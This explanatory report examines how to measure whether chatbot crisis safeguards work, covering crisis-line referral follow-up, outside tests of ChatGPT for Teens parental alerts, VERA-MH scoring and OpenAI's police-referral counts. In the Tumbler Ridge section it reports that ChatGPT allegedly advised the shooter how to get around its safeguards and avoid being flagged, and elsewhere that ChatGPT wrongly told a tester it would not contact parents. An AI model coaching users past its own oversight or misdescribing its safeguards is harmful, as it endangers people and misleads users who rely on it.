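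Surveys can reach people whom neither the company nor the helpline could identify. For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 American adults, recruited through a mental health charity, about their most memorable use of a chatbot in a crisis. As mentioned earlier, none had used a crisis line after a chatbot's referral. How much this shows depends on how many of them had received a referral. If they were a random sample, the true rate of using a crisis line after a referral could still be as high as about 5% if all 53 had received one, or 18% if only 15 had. But the respondents were volunteers, and only four described active suicidal thoughts.

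Some of them found help elsewhere. After using the chatbot, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. A checker who asks only about the helpline would count all these people as failures, so the question should also cover other kinds of help.

A survey may also reveal that users never noticed a referral. Crisis Now reports that 41% of young people who used generative AI for their mental health did not recall any encouragement to get professional help. Some may have had problems too minor to need professional help, and others may have forgotten being encouraged to get it, so a checker would need the transcripts to know how many referrals the AI should have made but didn't.

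### An early trial on the Koko app

The most useful early evidence comes from Koko, an app where people posted about their troubles and other users replied. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested whether a short intervention could persuade more people in crisis to use crisis services. Morris co-founded Koko.

The app randomly divided 39,450 people who signed up in August and September 2017 into two groups. Software screened their posts, and human moderators judged the less certain cases. Together they identified 1,580 users as possibly in crisis. All of them saw a list of crisis services. The 805 users in the control group then carried on as usual, while the app asked the other 775 how likely they were to use the services. Those who answered "not likely" could open short messages about common worries.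 For example, someone who feared that a helpline would send the police could read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

Five hours later, the app asked users in both groups whether they had tried any of the services. Only 652 people (41.3%) answered. Among those who answered, 48.9% of the intervention group and 39.8% of the control group said yes.

Asking people about their intentions would have given a very different result. Only 21.8% of the intervention group had said they were "very likely" to use the services, and 43.3% of those who had answered "not likely" later reported using one.

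The later reports may be wrong too, because nobody checked them with the crisis services. The researchers list the service as unknown for more than two fifths of the people who said yes. Of the users who had told the app they weren't in crisis and who answered the later question, 40.7% said they had used a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of them had been hiding a real crisis. Alternatively, people may have counted opening a web page as trying the service. People in the intervention group may also have felt more pressure to say yes, because they had just read messages encouraging them to call.

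If the intervention worked, it's unclear which part was responsible. No particular message was associated with higher use, and the question about likelihood may have had an effect by itself.

### When most people don't answer

Suppose a chatbot refers 1,000 people to a crisis line and later asks all of them whether they made contact. Three hundred answer, and 120 of them say yes. That is 40% of those who answered, but the rate among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the other 700 made contact, to 82%, if all of them did.

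In general, let *r* be the share of people who answer and *y* the share of answers that are yes. Then:

lowest possible rate = *ry*

highest possible rate = *ry* + (1 − *r*)

The gap between the lowest and highest possible rates is the share of people who didn't answer, here 70 percentage points. Asking more people doesn't shrink the gap if the same share of them answer. With 100,000 referrals and 30,000 answers, the range would still be 12% to 82%. A company might instead publish 40% with the usual margin of error for 300 answers, about 34% to 46%. That margin allows for chance in who answered, but not for the possibility that people who found help were more willing to reply.

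The table shows what could narrow the range. Each row starts again from the original 300 answers.

| What the checker does | Result | Possible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 700 people remain unknown | 12–82% |
| Sends a reminder to all 700 | 300 more answer, and 60 say yes | 18–58% |
| Picks 100 of the 700 at random and tries much harder to reach them | 80 answer, and 16 say yes | 23–37% |
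| Gets a helpline count based on individual codes | 200 different people made contact | 20–82% |
| Assumes that those who didn't answer were no more likely to have made contact than those who did | No new information | 12–40% |

The random sample of 100 narrows the range most because it represents all 700. Between 16 and 36 of the 100 made contact, which suggests that 112 to 252 of the 700 did. Adding the original 120 gives 232 to 372 people. The sample's margin of error widens the range to roughly 18% to 44%, which is still much narrower than the range from reminding everyone.

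The helpline's count raises only the minimum, because some people will have used the ordinary number without giving their code. The assumption in the last row takes no extra work, but it could be wrong. People may not answer because they are in hospital, or because they got help and want to forget the episode. On Koko, 50.6% of the people who didn't answer were at high risk, compared with 45.8% of those who did, but the difference may be due to chance.

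These ranges also depend on every answer being accurate. If 20 of the 120 people who said yes had only looked at the helpline's website, the minimum would be 10%.

The same calculation shows how much the Koko result depends on people who didn't answer.

| Group | Users in crisis | Answered | Said yes | Possible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | 775 | 325 | 159 | 20.5–78.6% |
| Control | 805 | 327 | 130 | 16.1–75.5% |

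Jaroszewski and colleagues also report the two lowest rates, 20.5% and 16.1%, as results for the full sample. Those figures treat everyone who didn't answer as not having used a service. The ranges overlap too much to show whether the intervention worked.

If the people who didn't answer used crisis services at the same rate in both groups, whatever that rate was, the intervention raised use by about 3 to 4 percentage points, not 9. The benefit disappears if nonrespondents in the control group used services about 6 or 7 points more often than nonrespondents in the intervention group. Such a difference isn't especially likely, because nearly equal shares of the two groups answered and those who did had similar risk levels at the start. But the researchers couldn't rule it out, and a modest benefit is probably the safest reading.

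### What is known about current chatbots

Koko's messages were fixed text that users chose from a menu. ResourceBot also follows fixed rules. Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues developed it to encourage people to use services such as 988, and describe it in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (2024). A current chatbot could discuss a person's own reasons for not calling, but Zuromski and colleagues found no research on whether this leads more young people to get help.

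Research on real users is scarce. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) found 11 studies that met its criteria, one of which was a pilot randomised trial. Many of the others tested chatbots with invented cases or standard questions.

The newest evidence also comes from simulated users. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026, in which a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down the referral. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help, only 173 (2.0%) asked what was stopping the user. Chatbots therefore rarely attempt what the Koko intervention was designed to do. But a simulated user can't ring a helpline, so the study doesn't show whether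 asking would help.

Getting chatbot users to contact a crisis service might be harder than it was on Koko. Among Koko users who were unlikely to use one, the most common reason was that they just wanted to chat (53.1%), which they can already do with a chatbot. The next most common was not wanting anyone to call the police (42.5%), and a factual answer may do more to address that concern.

As Zuromski and colleagues describe, it is still an open question whether warm handoffs bring more young people to a counsellor or improve what happens to them afterwards. Companies would also have to decide who is responsible for the person during the transfer.

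A trial could randomly offer some users a direct connection and others a phone number, but it would have to measure both groups in the same way. Suppose 1,000 people receive each offer, and 300 in each group reach a counsellor. The crisis line can identify all 300 direct transfers, but only 60 of the people who dialled the number mention the chatbot. Its records would make the direct connection look five times as effective, even though it made no difference. Asking both groups a day later whether they reached a counsellor would avoid this error, although many people wouldn't answer.

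ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature can help only users who have set it up. NPR (2026) found several existing users and one new user who had never been notified about it in the app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. To judge how many people in crisis it could help, a checker would need to know how many of the users OpenAI considers at serious risk have a trusted contact.

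Trials should check whether people were harmed as well as whether they reached help. Olisaeloka and colleagues found that only two of 21 studies of mental health chatbots formally monitored adverse events, and none defined what counted as one. In one of the two, staff had to correct the chatbot 13 times, for example after it gave inappropriate medical advice. Five of the 21 studies excluded people with suicidal thoughts, who are the most likely to need a crisis referral.

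In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, one person became frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling. A trial that counted only calls would record this as a failed referral but would not record the person's distress.

### Contacting people again

The 988 network has a procedure for contacting people after a crisis, and chatbot companies could borrow much of it. 988 Lifeline's *Crisis Center Guidance* (2012), updated in 2023, requires centres to offer follow-up calls to everyone who confirms having had suicidal thoughts in the past 24 hours. Those who accept should receive the first call within 24 to 72 hours and at least two calls in total. If someone doesn't answer a scheduled call, the centre should try at least three times, including once on a different day.

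The model consent form covers whether the counsellor may leave a voicemail, how much it may say, and what to do if someone else answers. A careless message can reveal the crisis to another person. For example, a violent partner might see the notification "Did you call the suicide line?" on a locked phone. A neutral message such as "Here is the check-in you asked for" is safer. Koko sent its question by app notification, text or email, but 988 Lifeline advises against email for follow-up, partly for privacy reasons.

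Koko relied on terms and conditions that let it share users' posts for research. Jaroszewski and colleagues ask how much users should know about such experiments. A chatbot could ask for specific consent just after showing the crisis number, so the question doesn't delay a call. For teenagers, the company would also need to check the law, because US states differ on when minors can consent for themselves.

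People who refuse follow-up still belong in the calculation. If 500 of 1,000 people referred to help agree to follow-up and 300 of those answer, the company doesn't know whether the other 700 reached it.

Some people will reply that they are still suicidal, so whoever asks the question must be prepared to help them. The 988 Lifeline requires the people who make its follow-up calls to have trained as crisis counsellors. If a chatbot company sends the question automatically, it needs a way to connect anyone who gives this reply with a counsellor at once.

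Follow-up may also help people directly. 988 Lifeline cites a study of 550 callers in which 79.6% of those interviewed said that the follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves. This figure reflects what people who had accepted the calls believed, and doesn't compare them with people who received none. Stronger evidence comes from a randomised trial in five countries, in which a programme of nine contacts over up to 18 months reduced suicides among people who had left an emergency department. Trials of briefer outreach have had mixed results, and a single automated question is a much weaker intervention than any of these programmes.

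If follow-up changes what people do, it can also distort the measurement. Someone who hadn't called the helpline may call because of the message, then answer yes. The checker should ask when the person made contact and count any contact after the message separately.

Even for 988, little of this is public. Draper, who writes for a company that sells follow-up software, reports that nearly 22% of callers in 31 states received follow-up, and that none of the 21 state dashboards in a recent review showed the figure. Centres must offer follow-up only to callers with recent suicidal thoughts, so the 22%, which is a share of all callers, can't be used to check whether centres follow the rule. Draper wants states to publish how many people were offered follow-up, how many accepted and how many received it. A chatbot company could publish the same three numbers, along with how many people it referred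 and how many reported reaching help.

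## Testing alerts and crisis referrals from outside the company

Someone without access to a company's logs can still test whether its alerts reach parents by posing as both a teenager and a parent. The tester opens two accounts, links them, writes a conversation that plainly calls for an alert, and watches the parent's phone and inbox. Because the tester wrote the conversation, they don't have to find ones that the company's software missed, which is the hardest part of checking logs.

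However, the tester sees only the test conversation and whether an alert arrives. If none does, the software may have missed the conversation, a reviewer may have judged it not serious enough, or a spam filter may have caught the email. It's also possible that alerts weren't active yet on that account, in which case the test was invalid. OpenAI says this happened in the Common Sense Media test mentioned earlier.

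### Four invented teenagers

ChatGPT for Teens is a set of safeguards and settings for accounts that OpenAI knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, published on 18 August 2026, said the company was adding alerts about eating disorders to its existing alerts for parents. The same day, Torney and Radesky, writing for Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how long the alerts take and how often the system fails to send them.

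The institute published its own findings in October in Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half from before the launch and half from after. To test the alerts specifically, staff created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account before sending the first message. They divided the accounts among four invented teenagers: one with suicidal thoughts, one who self-harmed and two with eating disorders. Each teenager had a backstory and instructions for how the disclosures should become more serious.

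The testers held conversations lasting under 5, 15, 30 or 45 minutes, and for two personas also 60 minutes, to find when an alert would go out. The disclosures were explicit from the first few exchanges, but no alert arrived.

The institute had expected alerts within an hour. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* quotes OpenAI's head of youth and families, Lauren Jonas, as saying the company aims to notify parents within an hour of the prompt. OpenAI doesn't mention this aim on its help page for parents.

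Alerts did arrive in the institute's wider testing, in which staff entered hundreds of mental health prompts on two other accounts, each registered to a 13-year-old.

| | New accounts | Account used before the launch | Account used after the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of account | Free | Paid | Paid |
| Test prompts | One conversation of up to an hour | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists thought needed a crisis resource | Not counted | 541 | 251 |
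| Alerts | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | – | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis disclosure | Within the hour of testing on the topic |

Three of the four alerts concerned suicide or self-harm, and one concerned disordered eating. An alert rate can't be calculated from the two alerts for 541 prompts, because one alert may cover a whole conversation and many of the prompts were about conditions for which OpenAI doesn't promise alerts. The delays are also uncertain. The alerts after the launch didn't include the time of the conversation that triggered them, and if the earlier alerts didn't either, the one that came after three days may have been a quick response to a later prompt.

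The institute's interests could bias it in either direction. According to the Los Angeles Times, its funders include the OpenAI Foundation, and OpenAI reviewed a draft for factual accuracy but had no say over the findings. Common Sense Media also sponsored Adam's Law, so it has a stake in showing that chatbots need regulation. These interests are more likely to have affected the overall rating, "Unacceptable Risk", than to have affected the count of alerts in an inbox.

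### Why the new accounts got no alerts

While reviewing the draft, OpenAI gave the three-hour linking delay mentioned earlier as its explanation. Some of the institute's accounts had passed three hours and others hadn't, but the institute didn't publish how many were in each group. OpenAI also suggested to Engadget that a technical issue may have delayed alerts, which might explain the accounts that had passed three hours.

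The testers could hardly have known about the delay, because OpenAI's help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT* doesn't mention one in a version from around the beginning of August. But they had some reason to expect delays. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards — but Safety Gaps Remain* notes that the Family Online Safety Institute reported in November 2025 that enforcement of the parental controls was delayed.

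The Youth AI Safety Institute instead believes that alerts depend on how much an account has discussed sensitive topics over time, rather than on how serious any one conversation is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework would have little protection in a first crisis.

| Account at the time of the crisis conversation | If the linking delay is the cause | If the lack of history is the cause |
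|---|---|---|
| Linked an hour ago, no history | No alert | No alert |
| Linked a day ago, no history | Alert | No alert |
| Linked weeks ago, used only for homework | Alert | No alert |
| Linked weeks ago, many crisis conversations | Alert | Alert |

Most of the published evidence comes from accounts like those in the first and last rows, where the two explanations predict the same result. The best evidence against OpenAI's explanation is that the new accounts that had passed three hours produced no alerts, but nobody outside the institute knows how many of these accounts there were.

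The dates of the later alerts count somewhat against the institute's explanation. Its screenshots show that the suicide alert came from testing on 28 August, three days after that round began. Unless the account was already in use, it had days rather than weeks of history by then. The eating-disorder alert came from testing on 11 September, one day after OpenAI switched that kind of alert on. The accounts that produced alerts were also paid, while the new accounts were free. OpenAI doesn't say that paying affects alerts, but the test can't rule it out.

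The eating-disorder alerts did not start until 10 September. Two of the four personas had eating disorders, and any conversations they had before that date could not have triggered these alerts. At least one free account in the testing was in use on 17 September, so some of their conversations may have taken place after the alerts began.

The institute could settle part of the dispute by publishing when it linked each account and each conversation's start and end times. OpenAI holds the rest of the evidence. For each account, it could say when alerts became active, whether the software flagged the conversation, what a reviewer decided and whether any message went out. A flag that went no further because the link wasn't active yet would support OpenAI. If the software never flagged the conversations on active accounts, then detection failed. If reviewers rejected the flags, both explanations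 would be wrong. The accounts belong to the testers, so OpenAI wouldn't have to expose any real teenager's conversations.

Even if OpenAI is right, parents should know what happens if a crisis occurs in the first three hours after linking accounts. According to the help page, it takes a "few hours" before alerts "can be sent", which could mean that early alerts arrive late or never arrive. None of the new accounts received a late alert. So if the linking delay explains the missing alerts, OpenAI doesn't go back to conversations from those hours, and a parent who links accounts because she is worried about her child that night may not be alerted.

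### What zero alerts can show

Let *p* be the chance that a conversation like these produces an alert. If the tests are independent, the chance of getting no alerts in *n* valid tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 12 tests, a cautious reading of "more than a dozen", the upper bound on the alert rate is about 22%. So 12 tests without an alert are compatible with a system that sends an alert for about one such conversation in five. If only four of the tests were valid, the bound rises to 53%.

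| Valid tests, all silent | Highest compatible alert rate (95% bound) | Chance of this result if the true rate is 50% | Chance of this result if the true rate is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 1 in 4,096 | 1 in a trillion |
| 4 | 53% | 1 in 16 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 95% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |

The last column shows that four valid tests would be enough to reject the idea that alerts nearly always arrive, which many parents probably assume. To rebut that, OpenAI would have to show that nearly all of the tests were invalid, not just most of them, or that something stopped alerts from several accounts at once.

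The 12 accounts shared four scripts, so the tests weren't fully independent. If the outcome depends entirely on the script, the accounts amount to four tests and the bound is 53% again. If one technical fault blocked every alert that week, they amount to one test.

More accounts would help only if they were valid and differed from one another. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 valid, independent tests without an alert. Even then, the result would apply only to similar conversations on similar accounts, not to teenagers in general.

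### A better test

Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that the institute formally asks companies for information before testing and shows them its findings afterwards. But OpenAI's three-hour condition came up only after testing, when the institute shared its findings.

1. **Agree on the protocol.** Before any testing, the institute and OpenAI agree in writing on what makes a test valid, how long to wait for an alert and which results count as failures. Clinicians whom neither side employs decide which scripts call for an alert under OpenAI's published policy.
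2. **Confirm that the link is active.** OpenAI could give parents a button that sends a test alert, much like the one on a smoke alarm. This would show that messages get through, and families could use it too. OpenAI would still have to confirm that monitoring had started.
3. **Include a case known to trigger an alert.** The two sides choose one script that has already produced an alert and run it on a few accounts throughout the test. If it produces nothing, the system is down or the set-up is wrong, and silence on the other accounts means little. OpenAI shouldn't see the other scripts, or it could prepare for them.
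4. **Stagger the waiting times.** Testers use 15 accounts for each of the four rows in the table of predictions, all of the same type, and assign the scripts at random.
5. **Include harmless conversations.** Some accounts discuss a sad novel or a school essay on suicide prevention. Otherwise, a system that alerts parents about everything would get full marks.
6. **Watch every channel for a week.** Testers check email (including spam), text messages and push notifications, and note the time of each arrival.
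7. **Compare records afterwards.** The testers reveal which accounts they used, and OpenAI hands over the flags, reviews and sending records for them.

Suppose alerts come from none of the 15 accounts linked an hour earlier, 11 of the 15 linked a day earlier, 12 of the 15 used only for homework and 13 of the 15 with many crisis conversations. The linking delay would then explain nearly all the missing alerts. If the numbers were 0, 0, 1 and 13, the institute would be right that an account's history matters. Fifteen accounts per group are enough to tell these results apart, but not to measure a failure rate precisely. A group with no alerts would be compatible with a true alert rate of up to 18%.

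People review these conversations, so a test with dozens of invented crises could delay help for a real teenager. Spreading the test over several months would reduce the burden on reviewers and make it harder for OpenAI to add more of them just for the test. The test could also involve the police, because in 2025 OpenAI was working on a process for contacting law enforcement when it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent. An independent person should therefore hold the list of test accounts and be available to confirm that a case is a test before anyone sends the police.

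Waiting times matter for other safeguards too. The institute used accounts registered to 19-year-olds to test whether ChatGPT would notice that a user was really 13. After about 1,000 prompts over seven days, none of the accounts had moved to the teen version. But OpenAI says its age prediction can take up to two weeks, according to *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026). A three-week test would have avoided that argument.

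### Testing Trusted Contact

Outsiders could test Trusted Contact, the version of these alerts for adults, more easily than the parental alerts. OpenAI's one-hour target for human review gives testers a time limit to check. A notice also appears on screen before a review, so when no alert arrives, testers can tell whether the software missed the conversation or something went wrong later. They can't tell this with a parental alert.

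One tester plays the user and another plays the contact, who must accept the invitation before the test begins. The user should enter both an email address and a phone number for the contact, so that one faulty channel doesn't ruin the test. The conversation should be about suicide specifically, because OpenAI's help page describes the trigger as talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern, although its announcement refers to self-harm more broadly.

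Suppose testers hold 20 such conversations (the figures are invented). The notice appears in 15 of them, and the contact receives an alert in nine, seven of them within an hour of the notice.

- The software detected 15 of the 20 conversations, or 75%. No contact could have received an alert about the other five.
- At least seven of the 15 reviews took less than an hour. The true number could be as high as 15, because the two late alerts may have been slow to arrive after a quick review, and a reviewer who decides against an alert leaves nothing for the testers to see.
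- In six cases the notice appeared but no alert came. Reviewers may have rejected them or not finished, or the messages may have got lost.

These results couldn't prove that OpenAI had missed its one-hour goal, even if every alert came late, because the goal applies only to the review. The total delay matters more to the user, and testers can measure it exactly whenever an alert arrives.

### Crisis referrals on 201 prompts

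A crisis referral is easier to test than an alert because it appears in the conversation. The institute wrote 390 mental health prompts, and three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them warranted a crisis resource. Testers entered these prompts through accounts registered to 13-year-olds before and after the launch.

| ChatGPT's reply included | Before the launch | After the launch |
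|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline, such as 988 or Crisis Text Line | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of the three above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" or "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

The fourth row is the fairest measure of missed referrals, although the fall in hotline numbers got the most attention. The psychiatrists had judged that a prompt needed a crisis resource, which didn't have to be a hotline. The fourth row fell by about six prompts out of 201, which could easily be chance, since ChatGPT can answer the same prompt differently on different days. Replies were also about half as long after the launch, and a shorter reply may name one resource where a longer one named three.

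More worrying, about a quarter of the replies in each period gave no resource. The institute requires a resource in 95% of replies to clear crisis disclosures. On suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT gave some resource for 88% of the prompts in both periods, but the share of replies with a hotline fell from 88% to 77%.

The averages combine large rises on some topics with large falls on others. Replies to prompts about depression named a hotline 63% of the time before the launch and 3% afterwards, while for substance use the share rose from 4% to 58%. ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though the experts said none of them needed one. If teenagers see unneeded referrals too often, they may stop reading referrals.

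The institute can't attribute these changes to the teen version, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September. It also didn't measure how consistently its testers scored the replies. A fairer comparison would run both versions in the same week, with several runs of each prompt and two people scoring each reply.

According to Fried, OpenAI replied that its larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18 users over the same period. Both findings could be true, because the number of displays can rise if more teenagers use ChatGPT or if it shows hotlines more often in ordinary conversations, as happened with ADHD. OpenAI may also count the help panels that ChatGPT shows beside its replies. To settle this, OpenAI would need to publish the share of under-18 crisis conversations in which a hotline appeared and explain how it identified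 those conversations.

### What automated tests measure

Testing by hand is slow, so developers increasingly use AI models to play the users and score the replies. A well-documented example for suicide risk is VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health). Staff at Spring Health, an American mental health company, developed it. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe the current version in *VERA-MH*.

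An AI model plays 100 personas, of whom 30 are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. In the recommended test, each persona has two conversations with the chatbot, of up to 30 turns each. A second model reads each conversation and answers up to 35 questions about it, most of them yes or no. Its answers determine the chatbot's ratings on whether it detected possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive and stayed within the limits of an AI. Testing one chatbot costs about $220.

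The early version was much less reliable. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025), the team used 10 personas and found that the AI judge matched individual clinicians on 41% to 60% of ratings, depending on the question. The team then made the scoring rules more specific. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues), six clinicians used a revised version to rate 90 simulated conversations. Corrected for chance, the clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.77 out of 1, and the judge's agreement with their majority view was 0.81.

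That is good agreement, but the most serious failures are harder to catch. The judge missed between 15% and 23% of the ratings that clinicians considered potentially very harmful, depending on which model was used. All the clinicians worked for Spring Health, so other clinicians might disagree with them more. They found how the simulated users communicated only somewhat realistic, and none of the study's personas was under 18.

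VERA-MH is useful for finding faults in what a chatbot writes. In just over half of the clinicians' ratings, the chatbot failed to ask whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently safe. A developer could test a new model for this before release. Such a test might have given early warning of a change that the institute noticed in ChatGPT for Teens. Nearly all replies to the 201 prompts contained a question before the launch, compared with 13% afterwards.

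But VERA-MH can't test alerts. It connects directly to the model and scores only the text, ignoring pop-ups and any escalation to people outside the conversation. It also treats each conversation separately, so it can't detect whether a safeguard depends on an account's history. If two companies used the same model in the same way, and one alerted parents within ten minutes while the other never did, both would get the same score. A high rating for guiding users to human care means the chatbot gave good directions. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether the scores predict what happens to real users.

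The text can even be wrong about how the product works. In one of the institute's conversations, on an account linked to a parent with alerts turned on, ChatGPT wrote that it wouldn't contact the tester's parents. The model may have had no information about the alert system. A teenager who believed the reply might have confided more than they otherwise would, and then learned from a parent that someone at OpenAI had read the conversation.

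## Reading company counts of reviews and police referrals

An outside tester can pose as a suicidal teenager, but one who poses as a would-be killer may bring armed police to their own door. Outsiders who want to know whether an AI company reports dangerous users therefore depend mostly on the company's own counts. OpenAI published one on 30 October 2026, when it announced that it had made over 200 law-enforcement referrals in the third quarter of the year. (In the terms used here these are escalations, but OpenAI and the press call them referrals, and "police referral" is clear enough.)

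### What "over 200" leaves out

OpenAI disclosed little beyond the total number of referrals. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that there was no breakdown by outcome or place, no figure for an earlier quarter, and no independent way to check the number. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, adds that OpenAI didn't say how many users or conversations the referrals came from.

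OpenAI probably has several of the missing figures, because its review process should produce them. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a process in which software flags an account or conversation and trained staff read it in context. They can dismiss the case, act against the account or pass the case on. A small share of cases then gets a deeper investigation using structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

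| Missing figure | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Cases flagged | If 200 referrals came from 300 flags, the software probably flags only blatant threats. If they came from 300,000, nearly everything depends on the reviewers. |
| Cases reviewed | A flag that nobody reads can't lead to a referral. |
| Delay | The police can't prevent an attack that has already happened. |
| Recipients | A checker can't ask the police for their side without knowing which force to ask. |
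| Duplicates | One person with two accounts, or one case sent to two forces, may count twice. |
| Outcomes | Only the police can say whether they received a case, looked into it and found a real danger. |

Delay is easy to overlook because a growing queue may not affect the totals. Suppose 100 cases a day need a human reviewer and the staff can handle 90. The company completes 90 reviews every day, so its published count looks steady while the queue grows by ten cases a day. After a month, 300 cases are waiting, and a new one takes more than three days to reach the front. By the end of the quarter, it takes about ten days. It would help to review first the cases that the software ranks as most serious, but people whose cases it underrates would wait longer.

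### From about 30 a year to over 200 a quarter

OpenAI used to refer far fewer people to the police, usually about 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which retells a Wall Street Journal investigation. In the summer of 2025, staff from several departments met to review about ten cases and settle the criteria for referral. The investigations team wanted to notify the authorities much more often, while the legal team argued for more privacy.

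The old figure of 15 to 30 a year is about four to eight a quarter, so the new figure is roughly 27 to 53 times the old one. The comparison is crude because the older number comes from unnamed people who spoke to a newspaper, and they may have counted cases, whereas OpenAI now counts messages to the police. But no plausible difference in counting would explain a rise this large.

A lower threshold probably explains much of it. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that February that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, so that it can treat a user as an imminent risk even if the user never mentions the target, means and timing of an attack. The table uses only invented figures to show how such a change can affect a count. In each column, 600 users write things during the quarter that the police ought to hear about.

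| | Old threshold | Lower threshold | Old threshold, better software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users the police ought to hear about | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Of these, flagged by the software | 300 | 300 | 480 |
| Of these, referred | 5 | 90 | 8 |
| Other users, referred by mistake | 1 | 110 | 1 |
| Published count of referrals | 6 | 200 | 9 |

Lowering the threshold raises the count from 6 to 200 but doesn't make the software better at finding dangerous users. It still does some good, because the police hear about 15% of the people they should hear about, up from 0.8%, though they also get 110 mistaken referrals. Much better software finds 180 more dangerous users but adds only three referrals to the count. Someone who saw only the bottom row would probably credit the wrong company with better detection.

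A count can also rise because more people use the product, or because the company starts to report kinds of cases it used to handle itself. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, also drawing on The Wall Street Journal, says OpenAI suspended the accounts of users who had asked for such recipes but reported none of them to the authorities. OpenAI had no legal duty to report them. If it began reporting these users, its total would rise sharply without any change in how it treats threats of a shooting.

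Only rereading samples of unflagged conversations from both periods, using the same criteria, would show whether detection has improved.

### Tumbler Ridge, stage by stage

The shooting in Tumbler Ridge is the best-documented case of a police referral that never happened. British Columbia and many victims are suing OpenAI over the shooting.

In June 2025 the future attacker spent several days describing scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's software flagged the account. Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, another retelling of The Wall Street Journal's reporting, reports that about a dozen employees examined the messages. Some saw a possible real threat and wanted to tell the Canadian authorities. Others doubted that the case met the company's standard, which a spokeswoman later described as "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The company's leaders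 decided not to refer the case, and OpenAI banned the account.

The user opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who come back, but it did not catch this user. According to O'Leary, the company discovered the account only after the attacker's name became public. The attack took place on 10 February 2026.

The software had flagged the first account, and people had read the conversations eight months before anyone died. The failure came at the next stage, when OpenAI decided not to contact the police. Since it sent no message, even a perfect delivery log would not have revealed the failure. A published total of police referrals for that quarter would have been one too low. Outsiders learned of the decision in late February 2026 from Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) and other reports.

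The second account involved a different failure, one of detection, and ChatGPT may have contributed to it. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) mentions a report in the magazine Mother Jones that the chatbot had advised the shooter on how to get around its safeguards and avoid being flagged.

People disagree about who made the decision in June 2025 and why. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, describes 30 complaints that people present at the shooting filed that September. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat against real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, calls it "absolutely false"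 that Lehane was involved. He says that the investigators report to him and that public relations plays no part in such decisions.

The plaintiffs say the investigators considered the threat credible, while OpenAI says it didn't identify planning that was both credible *and* imminent. Both statements could be true, in which case the decision followed the policy at the time and the policy was too strict. If the investigators also recorded the threat as imminent, the decision broke the policy. OpenAI's internal case file could resolve most of this uncertainty.

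OpenAI now says it would refer the June account to the police if it discovered the account today. O'Leary wrote on 26 February that the company had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which probably means before the attack. If the more flexible criteria were in force by then, reviewing recently banned accounts would have turned up the June case in time to call the police before the attack. She doesn't mention any such review. A company that lowers its threshold should review its recent decisions not to refer accounts, starting with those its staff disagreed about.

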